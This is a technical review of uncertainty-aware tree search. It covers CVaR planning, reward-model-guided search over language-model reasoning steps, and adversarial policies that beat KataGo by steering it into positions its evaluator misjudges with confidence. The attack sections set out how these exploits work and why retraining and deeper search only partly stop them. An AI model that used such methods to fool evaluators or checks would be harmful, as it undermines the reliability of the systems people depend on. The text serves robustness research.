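Rigter and colleagues tested the method on a betting game. The player starts with 10 units and makes six bets, each of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units. The probability of winning is unknown, but averages 10/11 under the prior. The table shows the player's final money over 2,000 games.

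| Search | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| CVaR with τ = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| CVaR with τ = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At τ = 0.03, the program hardly bets, which protects its 10 units but gives up an average of 49 units. The improvement at τ = 0.2 is less certain, at about two standard errors.

The game also shows the effect of ignoring uncertainty about the model. Another method optimized CVaR for a single model that used the average probability of winning, 10/11. At τ = 0.03, it ended with nothing in the worst 3% of games. In that model, the probability of losing the first two bets is (1/11)² = 0.8%. Under the prior it is 5.0%, because a first loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad. Two losses in a row are therefore common enough to fill the worst 3% of games.

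On a navigation task with uncertain travel times, the method with τ = 0.2 raised the average of the worst fifth of returns from 21.5 to 27.8 but lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 38.3. The method needs a reasonable prior over models and has to update it at each new chance event in the tree, which rules out complex priors. Rigter and colleagues suggest using a neural network to guide the search in larger problems, but their prior describes the environment, so it wouldn't account for the network's errors.

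### Spread without chance

In a game without dice or hidden information, nested CVaR makes no difference once the search has converged. Each move leads to exactly one position, so there is only one value to average. If a value network returns a single number for each leaf, the CVaR of that number is the number itself. The nested CVaR at any τ then equals the ordinary value of the best line, including any evaluation errors.

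Treating the final result as uncertain doesn't help either if the only outcomes are a win, worth 1, and a loss, worth 0. For a probability of winning p, the CVaR is 1 − (1 − p)/τ when p is above 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the three moves from the start, with estimates of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70, get CVaRs of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.40. The order is unchanged, so the program still plays move C, which actually wins only 10% of the time. At τ = 0.25, all three moves tie at 0. Entropic risk also keeps the original order, since with only two outcomes it depends only on p. Risk measures can change which move is chosen in a game with draws or scores, where a player may want to trade some wins for fewer losses.

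A program could compute a tail average from the scores that a search backs up, which vary even in a game without chance. But some of that variation comes from noise in the evaluator, and some from bad moves that the search tried but the program would never play. The table shows three invented positions where the program is to move, each with 100 leaf scores.

| Position | Leaf scores | Mean | Worst 25% | True value |
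|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong follow-up and four weak ones | 80 scores of 0.90, 20 of 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Five fair follow-ups | 100 scores of 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five follow-ups that the evaluator misjudges | 100 scores of 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The evaluator scores every leaf in the first position correctly, and the program can play the strong follow-up. The tail average still ranks this position last, because it counts the weak follow-ups as risks. It ranks the third position first, because the evaluator's error is the same at every leaf and the scores don't vary. The mean also overrates the third position, but it at least ranks the first above the second.

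CATSO and PATSO avoid part of this problem by applying CVaR to each move separately instead of pooling the scores of different moves. But in a game without chance, the returns they store for a move differ only because the estimated value of the next position changed during the search. A low value may come from an early simulation that tried a poor follow-up. A wide spread therefore doesn't measure outcome risk, though it may still be a useful sign that the evaluator is unreliable.

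A tail average measures the evaluator's ignorance only if the distribution comes from different evaluators, just as Rigter and colleagues' distribution comes from different models. If three value networks score a position at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the average of the worst third is 0.30, which is also the minimum that Sims and colleagues back up in offline learning. If all three networks wrongly score the position at 0.90, the tail average is also 0.90.

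## Search over language-model reasoning: reject the uncertain step, keep it or check it again

A language model writes its solution to a math problem one step at a time, and a program can search over these steps much as a chess program searches over moves. The evaluator is usually another network that scores unfinished solutions. Its scores can be uncertain because it is often given steps unlike its training data. The program can keep an uncertain step in case it is good, spend more computation on checking it, or reject it, as a search based on a lower confidence bound would.

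### From moves to reasoning steps

In this kind of search, a position is the problem plus the steps written so far, and a move adds another step, usually a line of text. There are no opponents or dice rolls. Two kinds of evaluator are common. A value model predicts the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from the current position. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and predicts whether a step is correct. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, identifies the field's two main bottlenecks as the quality of these scores and the amount of computation required.

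The computation MCTS requires helps explain why most of this work uses beam search instead. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. At each step, the language model writes several continuations of each one, the evaluator scores them all, and the program keeps the best and permanently discards the rest. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran both methods with a process reward model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS solved 63.0% and beam search 59.3%, but MCTS generated more than twice as much text. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, MCTS generated nearly three times as much text and solved slightly fewer problems, 84.0% against 86.3%.

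Beam search has no backup. It uses a step's score once, to keep or drop the step, and never averages it with later scores. It also never revisits a dropped step, whereas PUCT's exploration bonus eventually brings MCTS back to a neglected move. These experiments therefore don't test pessimistic backups directly. But both methods choose among many scored options, so both are exposed to the optimizer's curse and need uncertainty estimates that track the evaluator's errors. A penalty in beam search works like a penalty on the choice of final move in MCTS, except that it is applied at every step.

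### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

The simplest alternative to search is repeated sampling, in which the language model writes several complete solutions without an evaluator. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often each method produced at least one correct finished solution to a problem. Guided search did better than repeated sampling when the methods produced few solutions, but worse when they produced many.

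*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares search guided by a value model with plain sampling on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. With one finished solution from the language model Mistral 7B, guided search covered 75.4% of problems, compared with 52.9% for plain sampling. With 16 solutions, guided search covered 85.8% and plain sampling 90.8%. The setup gave search an advantage, because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept and so wrote roughly eight times as much text.

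The gap was larger on harder and less familiar problems. With 32 solutions, search guided by a value model was about 10 percentage points behind plain sampling on GSM8K and about 20 behind on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. On the hardest level of MATH, it was 23.9 points behind when the training data included that level and 32.8 behind when the data didn't.

To find out why value-guided search failed, Yu and colleagues completed partial solutions several times and counted a step as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failures came from selection, meaning the language model had written valid steps but the program dropped them all. In the rest, the model hadn't written any valid step at some point.

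Yu and colleagues found that choosing steps almost at random worked better than keeping the eight top-scored steps out of 64 candidates. They drew steps with probabilities proportional to exp(score / 10). If scores run from 0 to 1, the best-scored step is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. This method kept at least one valid step more often, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the two sets of problems at levels missing from the training data. A likely reason is that the top-scored steps resemble one another and fail together, while a random selection is more varied.

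These results come from language models with about seven billion parameters. GSM8K is now easy for stronger models, and Qwen3-32B solved at least 97.5% of it with every version of beam search and MCTS that Huang and colleagues tried. The measure also favors variety, because a program gets full credit for one correct solution among 32. That is reasonable when a tool such as a proof checker or a set of software tests can check the finished answers, but a program that has to give a single answer still needs to pick the right one.

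### Keeping uncertain steps some of the time

In their second paper, Yu and colleagues argue that value models are unreliable on steps unlike their training data and that search therefore drops good but unfamiliar steps. Their remedy starts with a value model that returns a distribution. It takes the language model's internal representation of the partial solution, x, and computes

v = x · b + x · (W + W₀) · ζ

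The learned weights b give the average value. W₀ is a set of fixed random weights, W is a set of learned weights, and ζ is a list of ten random numbers, redrawn for each sample. Training pushes v towards the correct label whatever ζ is, so W comes to cancel W₀ on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs the two don't cancel, and v varies with ζ.

This form of ensemble takes little compute because the language model processes the text once and only the last layer differs between samples. All the samples therefore share any errors in the representation.

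The program then chooses steps by Group Thompson Sampling. It draws one ζ, scores all the candidates with it, and keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this with new draws until it has enough different steps. If the draws keep selecting steps it already has, it fills the remaining places at random. An uncertain step with a mediocre average will occasionally score highest and be kept, but it won't automatically outrank better-known steps.

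| Finished solutions | Plain sampling | Value-guided search | With Group Thompson Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Group Thompson Sampling removed most of the flaw, but at 16 solutions it only matched plain sampling, which generates far less text. With a single solution it did worse than ordinary guided search, because a program that keeps only one path has no other to fall back on after an unlucky draw.

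Yu and colleagues also tried ranking steps by their average plus one standard deviation, which did worse than ignoring the uncertainty altogether. They suggest that such a rule favors steps with extreme uncertainty and overlooks their averages. The comparison includes no lower bound, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the standard deviation would help. If the uncertainty estimates are poor, adding and subtracting them could both do harm.

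Yu and colleagues report that on the harder MATH problems, where the value model is weak, knowing its uncertainty helps little, and they recommend improving the value model first. They also note that their method doesn't address predictions that are wrong despite low uncertainty.

### One wrong step and one right step

A lower bound could rank a correct step above a wrong one that the reward model scored higher, as a case from *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* shows. In one beam search on a MATH problem, the process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. Running the reward model several times with dropout gave score variances of 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, or standard deviations of 0.179 and 0.032.

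A lower bound with multiplier k ranks the right step first when

0.76 − 0.032k > 0.85 − 0.179k

This holds once k exceeds about 0.61. The table compares several rules. For the random draws it assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Wrong step | Right step | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.85 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| Score plus one standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.79 | Wrong |
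| Score minus half a standard deviation | 0.761 | 0.744 | Wrong |
| Score minus one standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.73 | Right |
| One random draw for each step | Highest 69% of the time | Highest 31% of the time | Usually wrong |

The example is favorable, chosen to show that uncertainty can expose a bad score. It also works only if k is large enough, and the right value may differ for another reward model or dropout rate.

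### Checking the uncertain step again

The method in the paper, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), doesn't subtract the uncertainty. It uses it to decide which steps to evaluate again:

1. The program scores each candidate seven times with dropout and computes the average and the spread.
2. It treats a step as unreliable if the spread is above a threshold of 0.003. The formula compares this with the standard deviation, but the threshold fits the paper's example only as a variance.
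3. It scores an unreliable step more times if the step's average plus a bonus comes within 0.04 of the best reliable step's average. It ignores the other unreliable steps for now.
4. It gives every step a number of follow-ups proportional to exp(average / 0.2), using the updated averages.

A second version of UATS trains a small controller by reinforcement learning to adjust the thresholds and budgets during the search.

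In the example, the program marks the wrong step as unreliable and scores it again. After seven passes, the standard error of its average score is 0.179 / √7 = 0.07, so an average of 0.85 could partly be luck. But if the average stays at 0.85 after more passes, the wrong step still gets 61% of the follow-ups and the right one 39%, because the last rule uses only averages. More passes give a better estimate of the reward model's average score under dropout, but they don't show whether that average is right.

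Completing a candidate solution provides new evidence about it, as further visits can in MCTS. When Yu and colleagues generated one full completion of each candidate and used the value model's score for the finished solution, selection improved by 1.7 to 6.0 points. UATS avoids these completions because generation is slow. In its measurements, generating one reasoning step takes as long as 18 passes through the reward model.

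UATS was more accurate than the alternatives for the same computing budget. The table gives the average accuracy over 15 pairings of a language model with a reward model, and over searches with 4 to 256 candidate paths. DORA, the strongest competitor, spreads its attempts over different lines of reasoning. AIME24 is a set of problems from a harder competition.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
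| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS with fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS with trained controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text reports 73.7% on MATH-500 for the trained controller, but the 15 results it lists average 72.4%. Even with fixed settings, though, UATS beat DORA in 14 of the 15 pairings on MATH-500 and in all 15 on AIME24.

Removing the uncertainty estimates lowered accuracy in all three pairings of language model and reward model tested. With fixed settings, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 2.1 points when the two models came from the same family, and by 4.3 and 6.8 points when they didn't. This fits the idea that uncertainty matters more when the reward model scores unfamiliar text. But the version without uncertainty also scored each step only once, so part of the drop may come from noisier scores. Neither this comparison nor the main results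 include a lower bound.

### What the theory behind UATS assumes

The paper supports its method with two theorems. The first assumes that each set of candidates includes an unfamiliar step with probability ε, that in that case the program chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss over T steps is then at least T · ε · ρ · Δ. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the expected loss over ten steps is at least 0.10.

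The second theorem concerns a program that scores each candidate K times at step t, averages the scores, adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / K), and picks the candidate with the highest sum. If K grows in proportion to t, the total loss grows about as fast as ε · √(T ln T).

The bonus doesn't explain the contrast between these results. K is the same for every candidate at a given step, so the program adds the same bonus to each and their ranking doesn't change. Picking the candidate with the highest plain average, or subtracting the bonus instead of adding it, would give the same choices and the same guarantee.

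The improvement comes from the second theorem's extra assumption that the scores are correct on average. If they are, scoring the steps enough times always identifies the best one. A reward model that consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake violates this assumption, and averaging more of its scores only reduces the estimated uncertainty around a wrong value. The theorem therefore supports repeated scoring as a way to reduce noise, but it gives no reason to prefer optimism to pessimism.

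### Which way the errors run

The same paper shows four steps from its searches, one for each combination of high or low score and high or low uncertainty. The table adds what a bound would do to each.

| Score | Uncertainty | The step | Subtracting the uncertainty | Adding the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Correct | Little effect | Little effect |
| High | High | Wrong | Helps | Harms |
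| Low | High | Correct, but unusually worded | Harms | Helps |
| Low | Low | Wrong | Little effect | Little effect |

In the two middle rows, the reward model's scores are uncertain and wrong, too high in one row and too low in the other. An uncertainty estimate gives the likely size of an error but not its direction, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Pessimism helps when uncertain steps are mostly overrated, and optimism when they are mostly underrated.

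There is good evidence that process reward models often overrate partial solutions. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) completed partial solutions many times and compared the success rates with the models' scores. Even leading process reward models tended to score too high, especially with weaker language models and on hard problems unlike their training data.

Choosing the top-scored step makes this worse. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes the chance that this step can no longer lead to the right answer. Suppose only one candidate is viable, its true value is two standard deviations above the others', and all errors are independent and normal. If there is one bad candidate, it outscores the viable step 8% of the time. If there are 63, at least one does so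 about 62% of the time. The risk also grows with the length of the solution. A program that follows a single path and has a 2% chance of a fatal choice at each step will make one in 45% of 30-step solutions.

The argument for keeping uncertain steps is strongest when valid steps are rare. Group Thompson Sampling reduced selection failures by 14% in the sets of candidates with the fewest valid steps, and by 6% in the others. This is consistent with the evidence of overrating, because most uncertain steps may be worse than their scores suggest even when the only valid step is also uncertain. A program that keeps 16 paths can include some steps that are probably bad. A program that keeps one path should choose the step with the highest expected value, which means lowering the scores of uncertain steps if they are usually overrated.

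Before choosing a rule, a developer can measure the direction of the errors by completing a sample of uncertain steps and checking the answers, as Park and colleagues did. They used the results to retrain the last layer of the reward model to predict quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10% quantile, which the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten. The 10% quantile is a lower bound learned from outcomes instead of from disagreement between networks. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates such quantiles with a different statistical method, which substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked steps reliably.

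Park and colleagues use the lower bound to decide how many attempts to make, not which steps to reject. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a probability C of at least one success takes log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For C = 95%, using a score of 0.5 as p gives five attempts, while using a lower bound of 0.1 gives 29, so a more pessimistic estimate leads to more attempts. The method reduced computation without reducing accuracy, because the program made fewer attempts at problems with a high estimated chance of success.

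### When the right path looks unlikely

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that ranks partial solutions by their probability under the language model. The program estimates these probabilities from N samples at each point and uses a reward model only to pick among the finished answers. The paper constructs a case in which the right next token (a word or part of one) always has probability 1/C. In this case, if N is C²/16 or less, ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half of the time, because rare tokens that happen to be sampled push out the right one.

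The remedy is to discard any token that appears in too small a share of the samples, so the required number of samples N grows almost in proportion to C instead of C². This is pessimistic about search uncertainty because it rules out options supported by only a few samples. The benefit appears only at large C. For C = 100, ordinary search fails in the constructed case with up to 625 samples, while the theorem for the new method requires at least 25,000.

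The theorem also requires the right path to be more probable, on average per token, than every alternative at every depth. He and colleagues give an example where this condition doesn't hold and a search that keeps one path drops the best solution at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it takes. So when the right step is unusual, a rule against rarely sampled steps fails, as does a penalty on uncertain ones.

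More search doesn't remove the reward model's errors. The bound on the total loss includes the term 2√(C̄ · ε²), which neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and C̄ is 1 divided by the probability of writing the whole right answer. For an answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, and a mean squared error of 0.01, the term is 1.86. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound is then too weak to guarantee anything.

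### Paraphrases are not independent evidence

Many steps in a reasoning tree are the same idea in different words. Huang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue the same partial solutions to GSM8K problems many times, and most pairs of continuations had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Their method keeps steps according to their scores but explores fewer follow-ups where the proposed steps are alike. In one MCTS test with Qwen3-32B, this cut the text generated per MATH-500 problem from about 134,000 tokens to 14,000, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Most of the other savings were smaller. Huang and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the variety among the language model's proposed steps, not the evaluator's errors.

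Near-copies also tend to share errors, so a reward model that overrates one wording of a mistake will probably overrate the others. Joo and Klabjan build this into a penalty on the whole set of steps that the program keeps. Their program chooses the set with the largest value of

(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities over all pairs)

The second sum counts each pair in both orders and each step paired with itself. B sets how large the reward model's errors might be. If similar steps have similar errors, the result is a lower bound on the true total value of the set.

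Suppose the program keeps two steps out of three and B is 0.2. Two paraphrases score 0.85 and 0.84 and have a similarity of 1. A different idea scores 0.76 and has a similarity of 0 to both. The two paraphrases have a combined value of 1.69 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.29. The better paraphrase and the different idea have a combined value of 1.61 − 0.2 × √2 = 1.33, so the program keeps that pair. The pessimistic rule favors variety here because the worst case is that all the chosen steps are wrong for the same reason.

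This approach improved search guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average and was the best method in 14 of 16 settings. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism can help in reasoning search. But the approach doesn't test a penalty on individual uncertain steps. Every step has a similarity of 1 to itself, so if the program keeps only one step, every candidate gets the same penalty, B, and the choice doesn't change.

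Paraphrases also distort visit counts in MCTS. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that each wording gets its own count and exploration bonus, so the search keeps returning to an idea it has already explored. They prove that if every inferior idea appears in m equivalent versions, the loss from exploring them approaches m times what it would be with shared counts. Their program replaces the counts with a network's estimate of how familiar a step is, and keeps a separate value for each branch. With the same trained language model, this change raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B.

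The familiarity network stopped learning before these tests, so its bonus went to steps unlike those in training. This optimism about unfamiliar steps worked, but the search took its values from finished solutions, scoring each one +1 if it agreed with the most common answer and −1 otherwise. No evaluator had to judge an unfamiliar, half-finished solution, so the search avoided the errors that a pessimistic penalty guards against.

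A lower bound can be too high if the search counts paraphrases as separate confirmations. Suppose the search finds ten wordings of the wrong step from the earlier example, each with a score of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.179. If the program treats their errors as independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.057, and the lower bound at k = 1 is 0.79, which beats the right step's bound of 0.73. If it treats the errors as fully shared, the standard deviation stays at 0.179, the bound stays at 0.67, and the program chooses the right step. Sharing visit counts between paraphrases would not solve this problem. It correctly lowers the exploration bonus for a familiar idea, but if the margin subtracted to get the lower bound also shrinks with visits, the larger count would raise the wrong step's bound.

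## When the evaluator is wrong and sure of itself

The case for pessimism as a defense against bad evaluations has three premises:

- When the evaluator is badly wrong, its uncertainty estimate is high.
- The penalty is large enough to offset the error.
- An opponent can't steer the game toward exceptions.

When the evaluator is wrong but its uncertainty estimate is low, a pessimistic backup applies almost no penalty. Experiments with KataGo show that an opponent can find positions where the evaluation is badly wrong, and that neither deep search nor extra training fully prevents this.

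### A penalty can favor the confident error

As shown earlier, a program using lower bounds at k = 1 plays move C, although C's true value is only 0.10. Increasing k doesn't help, because A and C both have an uncertainty of 0.02, so the penalty lowers both equally and C stays 0.15 ahead. At k = 30 the penalty is large enough to cover C's error, but the program still plays C. The guarantee then only limits the loss to 2 × 30 × 0.02 = 1.2, which is more than the difference between a certain win and a certain loss.

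The penalty can also turn a good choice into a bad one. Move D, the good but unfamiliar move from earlier, has a true value of 0.72. Suppose the evaluator now estimates this value correctly, instead of at 0.60, but still with an uncertainty of 0.15. The table shows each move's lower bound as k increases.

| k | A | B | C | D | Move played | True value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | D | 0.72 |
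| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 | C | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.57 | C | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.27 | C | 0.10 |

With the plain estimates, the program plays D. It switches to C when k exceeds (0.72 − 0.70) / (0.15 − 0.02), or about 0.15, and gives up 0.62.

A penalty on uncertainty shifts the search's choices from moves with uncertain value estimates to moves with more certain ones. This does harm when the uncertain move is sound and the evaluator's confident estimate for the other move is too high.

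### When errors and uncertainty go together

Uncertainty can be a good guide to error if nobody is looking for exceptions. Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, studied tree search with a partly wrong model of the environment, which can make standard MCTS perform much worse. Their modified search estimates the uncertainty of each transition in the model and favors the more certain ones, which changes all four steps of a simulation. It did much better than standard MCTS when the model had errors.

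The link between a model's uncertainty and its error can weaken when a program optimizes against the model, as it did in Lu and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot. Yu and colleagues' method for language-model search does not address errors with low uncertainty.

An opponent who looks for such errors needs very few of them. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one position in 10,000, and a penalty catches 95% of these errors. In 250-move games against ordinary opponents, the program would meet a bad error about once in 40 games without the penalty and once in 800 with it. But an attacker who can reliably reach one of the remaining positions can exploit it in every game.

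Finding weaknesses doesn't always require an attacker that uses a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which finds situations where multi-agent policies fail. It requires no training or access to gradients, and it isn't limited to one type of agent.

### What KataGo predicted in the games it lost

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect the weights, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. When the public played against it on a Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting specific errors, not by playing well.

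KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. An expert on the team analyzed one game in which KataGo could no longer save its stones after the attacker's move 189, though play continued for another 109 moves. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes KataGo's forecasts as confident long after the game is lost.

A different attack, which got KataGo to end the game too early, showed the error even more clearly. KataGo played 250 games without search. After its last move in every game, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but KataGo won only three games. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The attacker's network, which had been trained on such games, estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly its actual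 win rate of 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to judge these positions, though KataGo's had not.

These figures are forecasts of the result, not estimates of the evaluator's uncertainty. A forecast of 99% does imply little doubt about the result. If it were accurate, the result would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, and subtracting three standard deviations from 0.99 would still leave 0.69. But a separate measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement between several networks, might have been high in the same positions, and Wang and colleagues don't report one. The games therefore show that an opponent can find severe errors, but they are only indirect evidence that a good uncertainty estimate would have missed them.

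In some games, KataGo's forecast swung wildly before settling on a loss. In one randomly chosen game, this happened between moves 248 and 272. A program could treat such swings as evidence that the evaluation is unreliable, but this helps little if they come after the decisive mistake.

### How much search helps

The table shows how often Wang and colleagues' attacker beat KataGo, which at this point had no special training against the attack.

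| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures are each uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The program with ten million visits also used 1,024 search threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

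A better attacker might have won more often. This attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but the team's expert found that it had held a winning position in five of them. It made mistakes partly because it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions.

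More search could reduce losses without improving KataGo's judgment, for example by making it less likely to build ring-shaped groups. To test its judgment directly, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

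The fully trained attacker created harder positions. In five positions from games it had won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The attacker had trained against deeper searches and seems to have learned to set deeper traps. In the sampled games against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

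Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* why the depth of a trap matters. In the ring attacks, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the attack works best when KataGo spends few visits on that part of the board. They also found an attack with a short, fixed distance between the mistake and the loss, which won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but succeeded far less often beyond 1,024. Search therefore defends much better against shallow traps than against deep ones.

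A deep trap can stay hidden from a search that uses PUCT. Suppose the refutation begins with an opponent's move that has a prior of 0.001, and its value stays 0.10 below the leading move's PUCT value. With c at 1.1, the search first tries this move after about 8,300 visits to the position, since 1.1 × 0.001 × √8,300 is about 0.10. If the refutation then needs a second move of the same kind, the search tries it only after the first move has had about 8,300 visits, which takes about 560 billion visits to the original position. This is an extreme case, since real attacks also include moves with high priors, but it shows why ten times as much search may not be enough.

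A program that searches less when it is confident is even more vulnerable to confident errors. *Learning to Stop* (2020) trains networks to predict how uncertain a position is, so that the search can stop early when uncertainty is low. One network uses only the position, and another also uses the current state of the search tree. Stopping early saves computation in easy positions, but after a confident error it would end the search when the program needs to search more. The network that uses the tree has some protection, because the search may already have found scores that conflict with the original evaluation.

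### Three attempts to repair the evaluator

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses that try to correct the evaluator's errors instead of penalizing its uncertainty:

- **Extra training positions:** KataGo's developer started some self-play games from positions like those in the attacks.
- **Repeated attack and defense:** starting from KataGo, the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against that defender, for nine rounds.
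- **A different network:** they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

New attackers beat all three.

| Defense | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
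| Extra positions, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | No figure given | 78% |

The defenses worked well against the attacks they were trained on. After the developer added positions from the first row's attacker to KataGo's training data, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The attacker in the second row then reached a 75% win rate, using only about 9% as much computation for its total training as KataGo. Likewise, each defender in the nine rounds soon won most games against the attacker it trained against, but the final attacker still won often, even at 65,536 visits.

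Tseng and colleagues suspect that the errors come from self-play, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never have to correct certain mistakes. They say an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time, so the positions aren't hard for people. The errors don't come from a lack of playing strength either, and the vision transformer's failure doesn't support the idea that the convolutional design caused them.

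Defending against a much larger collection of attacks might still work. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Two new attackers, trained separately against the final defender, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. This defense also weakens ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

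### When some visits find the refutation

A penalty based on the spread of scores can catch an error that the evaluator's own uncertainty misses, provided the search reaches some positions that the evaluator scores correctly. Suppose a fraction f of the visits to move C return the correct value of 0.10 and the rest return 0.70. Then

mean = 0.70 − 0.60f

standard deviation = 0.60 · √(f(1 − f))

| Share of visits that find the refutation | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
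|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 5.5% | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

C's mean falls below A's 0.55 only when f exceeds 25%, but C's mean minus one standard deviation falls below A's 0.53 when f exceeds about 5.5%. The penalty must use the full standard deviation, because a margin that shrinks with visits, like Leela Zero's, loses most of this advantage. After 1,000 visits, Leela Zero's bound would not put C below A until f reached about 20%.

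In a two-player search, f tends to grow once the program finds the refutation, because the refutation is now the opponent's best reply. Suppose C has had 10,000 visits that all returned 0.70, and every further visit reaches the refutation. C's penalized value falls below A's after about 580 more visits, and its mean falls below A's after about 3,300. The program eventually rejects C under either rule, but it does so sooner with the penalty, which matters if it has to move before C's mean falls below A's.

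This kind of penalty might have helped in the ten positions that Wang and colleagues tested with increasing amounts of search. KataGo found a winning move in eight of them, sometimes only after hundreds of thousands of visits. A rule triggered by the first few bad scores might have needed fewer visits, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this. If no visit finds the refutation, all the scores are 0.70, the spread is zero and neither rule has any effect. The five positions that KataGo failed to solve with a billion visits may be close to this case.

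A minimax backup could react even faster. If the refutation is a single reply by the opponent, one correct score of 0.10 lowers C's value to 0.10 at once. But one wrong score of 0.10 would have the same effect on a good move.

### Sound moves with a wide spread

Like the tail averages discussed earlier, a spread-based penalty rejects some good moves. Suppose move G is worth 0.70 if the program follows it up accurately. The search finds the right continuation in 90% of visits and gets 0.70, but in the other 10% it tries a wrong one and gets 0.10. G's scores have the same mean and spread as C's at f = 10%, so G also gets a penalized value of 0.46. The program plays A instead and gives up 0.15, although the evaluator scored every position after G correctly.

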